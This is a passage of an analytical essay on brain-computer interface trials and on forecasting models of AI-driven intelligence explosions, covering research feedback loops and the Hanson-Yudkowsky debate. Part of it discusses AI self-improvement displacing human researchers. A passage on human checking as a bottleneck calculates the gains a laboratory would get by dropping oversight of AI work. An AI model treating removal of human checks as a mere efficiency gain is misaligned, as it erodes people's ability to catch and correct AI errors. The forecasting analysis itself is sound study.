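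4. A language model combines those probabilities with its knowledge of which words tend to follow which, and picks the most likely sentence from a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words.
5. The words appear on a screen. A synthetic voice that imitates the one he had before his illness can then read them aloud.

The language model matters because the network never identifies phonemes with certainty. If the network can't distinguish "b" from "p", the model uses context to select "bat" in a sentence about cricket and "pat" in one about a dog. Each sentence is partly the machine's guess at what the man is trying to say, and a wrong guess can produce fluent nonsense. One failed sentence included a request for "access to the premium waters for the anna doll". He can correct such mistakes by looking at buttons on the screen.

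He moves a cursor by imagining that he is moving his right hand. One decoder converts the brain activity into cursor movement, and another recognises an imagined squeeze as a click. He spends a few minutes or less each day calibrating both.

Both methods read commands on their way to the muscles, so a device that decodes attempted speech can't go much faster than a person can attempt to speak, however many electrodes it has. The man managed about 30 words per minute when he tried to make sounds and more than 50 after he switched to moving his face silently, which tired him less but still relied on the brain's commands for speech. To exceed the fastest human speech by a wide margin, as Musk promises, an implant would have to decode what a person means before those commands form, and the published speech trials don't attempt that.

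### The fastest implants in late 2026

Neuralink published preliminary results for speech in people with ALS on 28 October 2026. According to El Español, one participant reached 75 words per minute with an error rate of 5.8 per cent. *«Телепатия»* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the participant reached this level within a week. These are the company's own figures for one person. Another approach decodes attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a trial in which the faster of two participants typed 22 words per minute.

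| System and task | People behind the figure | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, attempted speech (El Español) | 1 | 75 | 5.8% of words |
| Card and colleagues, everyday conversation | 1 | 56 | 53% of sentences right at once |
| Card and colleagues, silent repetition of prompts | 1 | 50 | 3.5% of words |
| Card and colleagues, voiced repetition of prompts | 1 | 31 | under 1% of words |
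| Finger typing (Brown University) | 1 of 2 | 22 | 1.6% of words |

The fastest of these systems, at 75 words per minute, runs at a little under half the rate of normal conversation, which is about 160. At one bit per character, 75 words per minute is about 6 bits per second. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of the field, lists two speech implants from 2023, one of which was slightly faster. It reached 78 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and the other reached 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000. Both got about one word in four wrong. Accuracy has improved greatly in three years but top speed has not, as one would expect if the decoders were approaching a limit set by attempted speech. It could also mean that researchers gave priority to accuracy.

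Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. In the usual test, the user clicks on one highlighted square after another in a grid. With N squares, a correct click counts as log₂(N − 1) bits, and a wrong click cancels a correct one. On a grid of 36 squares, each correct click counts as 5.1 bits. Card and colleagues measured 2.9 bits per second, which would mean about one correct click every 1.8 seconds on such a grid.

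Neuralink claims much higher scores. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's announcements, gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse. Several participants have reached that range, and one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Some have also typed at up to 40 words per minute by imagining that they were moving their fingers. The company's target for speech is 140 words per minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

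Another company, Paradromics, claims a far higher rate for its implant on its *Clinical Study* page, more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. This benchmark measures the information the device collects, not what a person chooses to express through it. Paradromics (2026) announced that its first human participant used the implant for real-time speech in September 2026. She answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren by telephone.

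The most useful evidence on whether speed is the limit comes from everyday use. In nearly two years, the man whom Card and colleagues studied produced 1,960,163 words. At five bits a word, that is about 10 million bits, or 1.2 megabytes. At his average of 56 words per minute, producing them would have taken about 580 hours, and he used the system for more than 3,800. He spent part of the remaining time using the cursor, and the system was sometimes idle. Still, he relied on the link as his main means of communication and seems to have been sending words through it for less than a sixth of the time it was running. A faster link would have made those hours easier, but it would not have given him more to say during the rest of the time.

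### Bostrom's objections and the replies

Bostrom's doubts about interfaces predate all these trials. *SRG 4*, another 2014 post for the reading group on his book, summarises them, beginning with the risk to health. A person who cannot speak may sensibly accept brain surgery that a healthy person would refuse. Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026 and, according to Tesla Mag, reports no serious harm caused by the device. This is encouraging but not yet strong evidence, because even if each person had a one in ten risk of serious harm, a group of 21 would have no cases about one time in nine. The implant's threads also pulled back in the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, though after the company made changes, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 patients.

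Surgery may become safer, but implants would still have to compete with the senses. Bostrom writes in his book that the retina sends out nearly 10 million bits per second and that a large area of the brain is already devoted to interpreting them. A healthy person who wants information from a computer can look at a screen. This is a strong argument against implants that write to the brain, but Musk could accept it because his complaint is about output from people to computers.

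For output, a direct link would save only the time people spend getting words out, not the time they spend deciding on them. Someone who types 40 words per minute needs seven and a half minutes to type a 300-word page. If the page takes an hour to write, an instantaneous link would cut the hour to 52.5 minutes, a gain in speed of about 14 per cent. In general, if output takes up a share s of the time, even an infinitely fast link speeds up the work by a factor of no more than 1/(1 − s). The gain is large for someone dictating what is already clear in their mind but small for a mathematician, who spends most of the time thinking. Superintelligence presumably requires more of the mathematician's kind of work.

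Bostrom's third point is that the brain probably has other bottlenecks anyway. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* raises a similar possibility, that more electrodes may record more activity while the formation of a person's next intention speeds up much less. The best reply comes from Kurzweil's plan, which would add computing power to the thinking itself instead of just speeding up the messages. But if the brain has to follow what the artificial part does, it still limits the overall speed. Otherwise, the artificial part could probably do the work without it. The brain could instead contribute an occasional judgement that nothing else could supply, but a keyboard is fast enough for that.

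Bostrom's last objection is that there is no standard format for copying knowledge directly from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Two people may both understand the word "justice" even though the neurons involved have nothing in common that a direct link could match up. When people use language, they get around this by translating their own concepts into shared words and back.

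The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks trained models could translate between brains and computers. A neural network represents a word or an image as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and things with similar meanings get similar lists. He argues that brains and large networks learn to represent the world in much the same way, so converting one representation into the other should be fairly simple. The conversion might even be linear, meaning that each number in one representation is a weighted sum of the numbers in the other. Researchers could then estimate the weights from examples of brain activity paired with the matching embeddings.

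If this is right, it helps connectivity as well as bandwidth. With a common embedding, people who wanted to exchange thoughts directly would need one translator each, rather than one for every pair of people. Millidge foresees downloadable skills, shared memories, and eventually societies of linked human and artificial minds.

Speech implants lend Millidge's argument some support. The decoder that Card and colleagues built learns one man's private neural code and translates it into a public one. But they knew what he was trying to say during training, because he repeated sentences from a screen, and they couldn't prompt a half-formed idea that precisely. There are also only a few dozen phonemes, and the trial only read from the brain. Downloading a skill would mean writing to the brain, and it would probably have to change the connections between neurons permanently, since a copied pattern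 of activity might fade as a passing thought does. Millidge calls his post highly speculative and names the bandwidth for reading and writing as the one fundamental bottleneck. His reply to the problem of formats therefore assumes a solution to the bandwidth problem that Musk began with.

### Restoring lost function and exceeding normal ability

Implants can restore lost function. Card and colleagues report that their participant stayed in full-time work, wrote emails and talked with his family, with no researcher in the house. Carers needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the equipment and start the system. Few people have these implants so far, and Neuralink's device has no regulatory approval, but many of them can do things every day that they could not do before.

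There is almost no evidence that implants make anyone more capable than a healthy person. The best candidate is Nick's cursor score, which by the company's own count is slightly above the average mouse user's, but that is one person on one task. No comparable result exists for memory, reasoning or invention. El Español reports that Neuralink's engineers have built a function that lets a user start an AI agent through the implant. This is the nearest thing yet to the link Musk describes. It is a real gain for a person who cannot move or speak, but anyone else could give the same instruction aloud.

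Sumner Norman, a neuroscientist who co-founded Merge Labs with Altman and others, says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum". He thinks the devices that restore lost abilities will eventually create new ones. That may be true of the hardware, but an implant that greatly helps someone who has lost the use of their hands may still be worse than a working hand. Before his operation, Arbaugh moved a cursor by tapping a screen with a stick in his mouth, according to *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance's profile for *LIFE* magazine.

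Merge Labs was set up to develop brain-computer links for people who have the use of their hands. It announced $252 million of initial funding in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. Its founders want to reach many more neurons without putting implants into brain tissue. Their first idea is ultrasound, which can pass through several centimetres of brain and show details about a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of that size still contains dozens of neurons, so the company hopes to use added proteins, presumably delivered by gene therapy, to make the neurons' activity easier to detect. Core Memory points out that no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

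OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) justifies the investment by arguing that computers become more useful each time people get a more direct way to express what they want. It adds that AI will help by interpreting intent from "limited and noisy signals". The second point partly undermines the first, because people have less need for a high-bandwidth link as AI gets better at guessing what they want from a few words.

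The merge is also likely to take longer than improving AI alone. Merge Labs thinks of its work "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), and Millidge thought a working technology was feasible within a few decades. OpenAI expects AI to speed up the neuroscience and engineering involved, which could shorten the wait considerably. But AI that can do that may also be able to speed up AI research, and a laboratory can install a better program in an afternoon, without surgery.

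## The view that people using AI will speed up AI research until machines take over

AI research is already hybrid work, in which researchers use AI to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next model. Forecasters who hold this view expect this hybrid work to start the takeoff, with each better AI helping people build the next one sooner, until machines can do the research without them.

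The idea is common among AI researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including some from the laboratories that build the most advanced AI. They write that many leading researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technological revolution did, because of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

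Others expect a less dramatic change. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sets out both readings. AI-assisted research may be the early stage of the loop that I. J. Good described, or it may resemble the switch from machine code to modern programming languages. Programming languages also fed back into their own development. Engineers used them to design faster computers, which ran better programming tools, but no intelligence explosion followed. Whether a loop leads to an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, compared with how much harder the next one is to find.

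### The progress multiplier

A progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 3, a year's worth of progress takes four months. If the multiplier stays at 3, each further year's worth of progress also takes four months, so there is no explosion. Progress keeps accelerating only if the multiplier keeps rising.

The multiplier can be much lower than the time AI saves researchers would suggest. Suppose AI does half of a researcher's tasks almost instantly. The researcher can now do twice as much work, but the laboratory has no more chips than before, so many of the new ideas have to wait for an experiment. The multiplier is then well below 2. Doubling the output of every programmer at a laboratory could make little difference to its next model.

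### Who does the research at each stage

Tom Davidson, now a researcher at the think tank Forethought, built an influential early version in 2023, known as the compute-centric model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, all of which people do at first. AI takes over more of them as its "effective compute" grows, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Each automated task adds to the research effort, which improves the software and raises effective compute again.

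The length of the hybrid stage depends on the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20 per cent of the tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them. If the gap were a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grew tenfold a year, people would keep a share of the work for four years, or less once automation sped up that growth. Davidson set the upper end of the gap by estimating how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain. This was a reasonable approach when there was little other evidence. Both computing power and software have since improved faster than he expected.

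The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its model on a benchmark instead of the human brain. The model starts from the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete about half the time. The modellers extend the trend to a horizon at which they think AI could do all of a project's coding, then adjust for the supply of chips and for the help that AI gives along the way.

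The model has three stages:

1. People and AI share the coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff.
2. AI does the coding and people supply "research taste", the skill of choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. Human researchers are then obsolete.
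3. AI improves itself without people, possibly as far as superintelligence. The model puts superintelligence at the point where AI's lead over the best people is twice the best people's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the second stage, people decide what to try and machines do the rest, which is close to what Licklider wanted. How long this stage lasts depends on how good AI's research taste already is when the Automated Coder arrives, how fast that taste improves, and how much automated coding helps when chips are scarce. If a laboratory can run only a hundred large experiments a year, choosing the right ones helps more than adding programmers.

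In this model, people drop out before superintelligence is reached, so the hybrid starts the takeoff but doesn't become the superintelligence. Their exit can also be slow. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year in 26 per cent of cases and within three years in 43 per cent. His own estimates are higher, at 30 and 60 per cent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and production. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo doesn't put much trust in the model's dates for the milestones, and trusts it even less on the speed of takeoff.

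In METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa argues for a simpler model than the AI Futures Model, in which he counts 33 parameters. His own has eight. He especially objects to the AI Futures Model's sensitivity to the time horizon, because one assumption about whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier could shift the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by 21 years. In Kwa's model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, the same staff can put 1/(1 − f) times as much labour into each remaining task. At f = 0.5 the factor is 2, and at f = 0.99 it is 100.

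The two models differ over whether f ever reaches 1. The AI Futures Project models the automation of coding as an S-shaped curve that would level off at 105 per cent, so it passes 100 per cent at a definite level of capability, after which human programmers are no longer needed. Kwa's curve approaches 100 per cent without reaching it. Research in his model would stop if the people left, even at 99.9 per cent automation, whereas in the other model it would carry on as before once f reached 1. A system is hybrid if its research would stop without people, so the shape chosen for the curve determines whether each model ends in a hybrid system. Kwa chose his curve to be conservative, but no evidence yet favours either outcome.

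His model also shows that large savings in time can produce much smaller gains in progress. He raises labour to a power α, to allow for diminishing returns, and his ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35. With α near the middle, at 0.21, a hundredfold gain in labour multiplies research output by only 2.6. At the top of the range, the factor is 5. Kwa still expects research output to be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, but growth in computing power contributes more to that than growth in labour does, so a large part of the increase would not depend on a partnership between people and AI.

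In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a much shorter middle stage, in which people and AI both contribute substantially to research. They add human and AI cognitive labour together. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. If AI's contribution started at a hundredth of the human one and grew tenfold a year, its share of the total would rise from about 1 per cent to 9 per cent after one year, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three.

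Adding human and AI work together assumes that an hour of AI work can replace an hour of human work on any task. Kwa instead assumes that no amount of finished work on one task makes up for unfinished work on another. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution. Other forecasters expect gradual change mainly because of limits on substituting AI for people. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, faster in mathematics and computer science than in fields such as drug development that depend on slow experiments.

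### The condition for runaway growth

A simplified model shows when a partly human system can keep accelerating. It is an illustration, not any one forecaster's model. Let S be the level of software, E the research effort and H the amount of human labour, which stays fixed. Software grows at the rate

growth rate of S = E^λ · S^(−β)

The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The exponent λ, normally between 0 and 1, measures how much of any extra effort turns into progress. People and AI supply the effort together:

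E = H^(1−a) · S^a

Here a is AI's share of the research. Better software raises the AI part of the effort because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or faster ones. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

growth rate of S = H^(λ(1−a)) · S^(λa−β)

H is constant, so the growth rate rises with S only if λa is greater than β. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Dividing by β turns the condition into

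a · r > 1

The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which gives r = 1.2. At that value, AI's share has to pass 1/1.2, or about 0.83, before growth speeds up by itself. If r is below 1, even full automation isn't enough.

| AI's share of research, a | a · r | Time for each doubling of S, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 15% longer |
| 0.83 | 1.0 | the same |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 3% shorter |
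| 1 | 1.2 | 7% shorter |

The condition applies while a stays the same. If a laboratory keeps giving AI tasks that it does faster than people, effort jumps with each transfer, and progress can speed up for years while a · r is still below 1. An outside observer might mistake this for an intelligence explosion, but the speed-up ends when the transfers do. Acceleration during the hybrid stage therefore doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself.

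Even past the threshold, the acceleration can take years rather than a few months. With the values in the last row of the table, if software is growing at a rate that would double it every six months, the formula reaches infinity after about seven years. If β is 0.3 instead of 0.5, so that r is 2, it takes about two years and five months.

Kwa's model never crosses the threshold. As automation nears 100 per cent, the human share of the work shrinks in proportion to S^(−v), where v measures how quickly better AI leads to more automation. The growth rate then depends on S^(αv−β). In the ranges he uses, αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last unless people or chips are added. The model still produces at least a thousandfold gain in software efficiency by 2035, so an enormous change doesn't require an intelligence explosion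 in the strict sense.

In the AI Futures Project's version of the condition, AI's research taste must improve faster than good ideas become harder to find. In its fastest simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the last, with no new chips or further gains from coding. In other simulations, taste improves too slowly, and the explosion fizzles out until more computing power arrives.

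### Where connectivity comes in

These models represent connectivity with the exponent λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year, but if it is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its progress. Progress is lost when researchers unknowingly repeat each other's experiments, wait for each other's results, or spend time in meetings to prevent such duplication and delays.

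Better connections between researchers should raise λ, which is part of r. With β at 0.5, raising λ from 0.45 to 0.6 moves r from 0.9 to 1.2. In principle, a better way of sharing results could turn a loop that dies out into one that accelerates, without anyone becoming more intelligent. This gives Heylighen's idea of friction a place in an equation.

However, a single number can't describe a network. A hundred researchers in ten groups that never meet could have the same λ as a hundred who all read the same noticeboard, if those with the noticeboard wasted their advantage in some other way. The equation doesn't distinguish between the two networks or show which links to add. It also treats λ as fixed, although a crowd of AI researchers could have a very different value from a crowd of people. AI agents can pass each other far more information, which should raise λ, but copies of one model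 may have the same idea at the same time, which should lower it.

λ also affects timing separately from r. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, r is still 1.2, but the seven years in the example above become more than fourteen. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, accordingly treat diminishing returns to parallel labour as a quantity of its own. Kwa's α combines the losses from parallel work with the importance of labour relative to chips, so his estimate of it can't be read as a measure of how well researchers are connected.

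### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software quickly without more chips. Their argument starts when AI can already do all of the research, so it leaves out partial automation, and the outcome depends on whether r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden modelled the explosion in more detail, adding the size of the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software. Both papers rely heavily on estimates of r that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues made in 2024, so they aren't independent measurements.

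If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the first equation holds only when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. So r is the number of times software doubles in a year divided by the number of times effort does.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), cites studies of image recognition and language models in which the computation needed for a given result fell about threefold a year as software improved. A later study that combined many benchmarks found a fall of about sixfold a year. In Kwa's model, human labour doubles every year until 2029 and computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year. If labour accounts for a little under a quarter of the combined effect, the middle of his range, effort grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Threefold progress in software then gives r = 1.2,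 and sixfold progress gives r = 2. This is only a rough check, because it pairs past software gains with assumptions about future effort.

Kwa's own parameters imply a wide range for r, and they also show why its value is in dispute:

| What better software increases | Range of r implied by Kwa's parameters | r at the middle of his ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour and the number of useful experiments | 0.8 to 3.3 | 1.4 |
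| Research labour only | 0.1 to 1.2 | 0.3 |

He calls the inputs "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around, but the gap between the rows matters more than the exact figures. Past progress came from adding both researchers and chips. In a software explosion, the number of chips stays the same. If a better AI supplies only more labour, most of the past returns are no longer available, and r is probably far below 1.

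Supporters have two replies. The first is that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. That would justify the first row. This reply is convincing for small experiments, but less so when researchers have to test an idea at the full size of the latest model, because a laboratory tends to make its largest model as large as its chips allow. The second reply, from Lifland, is that a project with a vast supply of AI labour would move to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. It probably would, but today's researchers presumably have reasons for not doing more of this research already, and nobody knows how much of it there is to do.

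Another criticism is that the division above assumes steady growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring returns "off the balanced growth path", meaning when quantities are not all growing at constant rates, as work still to do. r looks lower than it is when effort surges and the results take a year or two to arrive, and higher when researchers are collecting the easy gains from a new method. Automation would be a much larger shock than either, and there is no past example of it to measure. The paper also lists estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as an open task, at least for a model that includes feedback through the economy.

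The AI Futures Project doubts that efficiency trends are the right thing to measure. It expects better research taste to drive any intelligence explosion, and it thinks direct estimates of how quickly taste improves are more useful. The objection is fair, since finding a way to train the same model with less compute is different from knowing which new model to build. But taste is harder to measure than efficiency, and the project says that only some of its parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Using taste instead of r therefore replaces an uncertain measurement with a judgement, though taste may be the right thing to estimate.

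Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, that is, that r is above 1. The evidence doesn't seem to justify much more confidence in either direction.

Even a value above 1 would not last forever, because no real system follows the hyperbolic curve to infinity. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody knows when the slowdown would begin for automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden allow for a slowdown with their limit on software, but the placement of that limit is also a judgement.

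### Several loops at once

Besides the software feedback loop, Forethought describes two others that could accelerate AI progress, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI helps to manufacture more of them. It gives the chip design loop about a 65 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, and the manufacturing loop about 80 per cent. Both are slower than the software loop because building a factory takes longer than installing a program.

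Loops can also reinforce each other. Suppose the amount of AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip power, and AI does all the research on both. In this simple case the two values of r add up. If software and chips are each at 0.6, the total is 1.2, so together they accelerate although neither would alone. If AI does only 5 per cent of the chip research, the chip loop counts for a twentieth of its value. This can still matter if software is close to sustaining itself. For example, if r is 0.9 for software and 3 for chips, the chip loop adds 0.15 and the total is 1.05.

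Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a whole economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation everywhere else lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this as long as automation of tasks advances fast enough.

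Of all these models, this one comes closest to a route in which people and machines keep working together. AI does all the software research, but people still do 95 per cent of the research in other sectors while growth explodes. The model's weakness is that it assumes fully automated software research from the start. That is most of what the other models are used to predict, so the six years begin after the hardest part is over. The result is better evidence about what would follow from such an AI than about whether people working with AI will build one.

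### Human bandwidth

None of the equations above has a term for human bandwidth. They treat human labour as a number of people or hours, and each task is done either by a person or by an AI. They leave out the time people spend explaining what they want from an AI, reading the result and, if it is wrong, working out why.

If someone has to check every task that AI does, and checking takes 5 per cent of the time the task used to take, the gain in labour in Kwa's formula falls from 1/(1 − f) to 1/(1 − f + 0.05f).

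| Share of tasks AI does | Gain with no checking | Gain with 5% checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 17 |

The time people spend checking AI's work matters little early in the hybrid stage, which may be why modellers leave it out, but near the end it becomes the main limit on the gain. At 99 per cent automation, people would spend about five times as long checking as doing their own work, and the gain could never exceed a factor of 20 however much more AI took over.

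MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss how the limits of human attention would affect society's decisions, but not how they would affect the research itself. They compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which events moved at their usual speed but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Human researchers would face much the same difficulty, and probably sooner.

If a faster link between people and computers halved the time spent checking AI's work, the gain at 99 per cent automation would rise from 17 to 29. Dropping the checks would raise it to 100 without any new technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the decision to automate AI research among the things its model doesn't yet explain, and the table suggests why a laboratory might make that decision before AI was as good as its researchers. Even if unchecked AI made mistakes that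 wasted half its effort, the gain would be about 50, three times what the laboratory could get by checking everything first.

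## The view that machines alone will overtake any hybrid

Forecasters who hold this view expect every hybrid to reach a point where the people in it hinder it more than they help, probably well before anything superintelligent exists. A laboratory that stops checking its AI's work in order to go faster has decided that it has reached this point. These forecasters accept that people with good tools outdo people without them, but argue that nobody can upgrade or copy the human part of a hybrid, so people hold the other parts back more as those parts improve.

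### Engelbart's plan and the UberTool question

Engelbart's 1962 plan for augmenting human intellect was a feedback loop in which his team would build computer tools for its own work, then use them to build better tools. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding, and the team broke up.

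Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the question of why the loop never became a runaway process as a test case in a 2008 blog debate. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very suddenly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another and spends millions improving them. It sells almost nothing until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work. Such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted only three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

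Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer to UberTool than anyone else he knew of. Engelbart had picked the most powerful invention of his century, had foreseen in detail what the tools would look like, and had a skilled team. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen a modern computer. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do what Engelbart's team could not.

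Yudkowsky agreed that the loop had failed. In his reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" (included in Hanson and Yudkowsky), he argued that it failed because every improvement had to pass through human brains, which the tools left unchanged. If Engelbart expected easier cutting and pasting to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 per cent. Most of the effort goes into finding good sentences and good arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that nobody can observe or edit. Yudkowsky compared the result to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running the compiler on its own code may make it 50 per cent faster, but only once, because it does not become any better at optimising.

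The team was also tiny compared with the world it depended on. If a company creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making its staff 50 per cent more productive adds only half a per cent to the total. Yudkowsky answered Hanson's question about AI by arguing that a tool that was itself a mind could take over more and more of the work the outside world used to do, so the improvement loop would no longer depend on millions of engineers.

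### The strength of the loop

Yudkowsky made "insufficiently recursive" precise with k, a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For tools, it can stand for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If k is constant and below 1, an initial gain eventually grows to 1/(1 − k) times its size, which is 1.11 times at k = 0.1, twice at 0.5, and ten times at 0.9. If k is 1 or above, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky put Engelbart's k far below 1.

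Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Its neutron multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It doubled this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

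Yudkowsky compares delayed neutrons to the slow instruments and robots that an AI might have to wait for. The comparison fits people at least as well. If a self-improvement loop needs human contributions to keep its multiplication factor above 1, it can keep growing, but only as fast as people contribute. If the machines later get the factor above 1 by themselves, growth abruptly speeds up. Yudkowsky warns that minds are not uranium, so the comparison doesn't establish whether this will happen. It does show how a hybrid could work well for years and then quickly fall behind.

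### Did Engelbart fail?

Some readers of the debate replied that Engelbart's tool already exists as the computers, internet and search engines that people now use. It also helps to improve itself, because nobody could lay out billions of transistors on a new chip without using current chips. On this view, the intelligence explosion has already begun, and the mind undergoing it is civilisation as a whole.

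Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He wrote that the mouse did take over the world and that humanity is growing explosively compared with the rest of the biosphere. But he saw the change as broad, slow and blended into ordinary economic growth, and he wanted to reserve the word "foom" for something fast compared with human society. One reader objected that such an explosion would always be about a dozen doublings away for anyone growing along with it. Another found little comfort in this, because humans might not be the ones growing along with it.

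The readers seem right about what Engelbart was aiming for, and the tool took a worldwide community to build, as Hanson's explanation would suggest. The example is weaker evidence for a takeoff. If computers had fed back strongly into invention, growth should have sped up as they spread. Yudkowsky cites a claim that productivity growth in developed countries, after allowing for extra labour and capital, fell from about 0.75 per cent a year to 0.25 per cent in the mid-1970s. Productivity figures leave out much of the value of free services, but an explosion in growth should still show up in them. Yudkowsky finds it plausible that, with unchanged brains and no superintelligent AI, 2000 to 2100 would bring roughly as much technological change as the century before.

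However, his diagnosis applies to tools that leave the thinking to people. Engelbart's system could move a paragraph, while a language model can also suggest what the paragraph should argue. Because the model does some of the hidden work, a modern hybrid may have a much higher k than Engelbart's team had. But k rises because more of the thinking happens in the machine, and each gain makes it easier to do without the person, so pointing to better AI doesn't by itself answer Yudkowsky's argument.

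### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's 2014 book compares the routes to superintelligence with a general formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. With equal effort, a system with ten times the recalcitrance improves a tenth as fast. The effort can grow, because a more intelligent system can help with its own improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If effort rises the same way but recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic.

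Bostrom considered networks and organisations hard to improve. People already put enormous effort into improving companies and governments, and he guessed that this raised humanity's total capacity by no more than a couple of per cent a year. Organisations also go out of date as conditions change, so part of the effort only prevents decline. He thought the internet was easier to improve, though he expected progress to get harder after the easy gains. He thought even a radical reform of organisations could produce only a slow takeoff, because organisations run by people work at human speed.

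Software doesn't have that limit. A programmer can change any part of a program, test it at once and copy the result to every machine. Bostrom also thought software's recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, could be very low at a critical moment. If an AI project had everything ready except one key insight, finding that insight could take the system from below human level to far above it.

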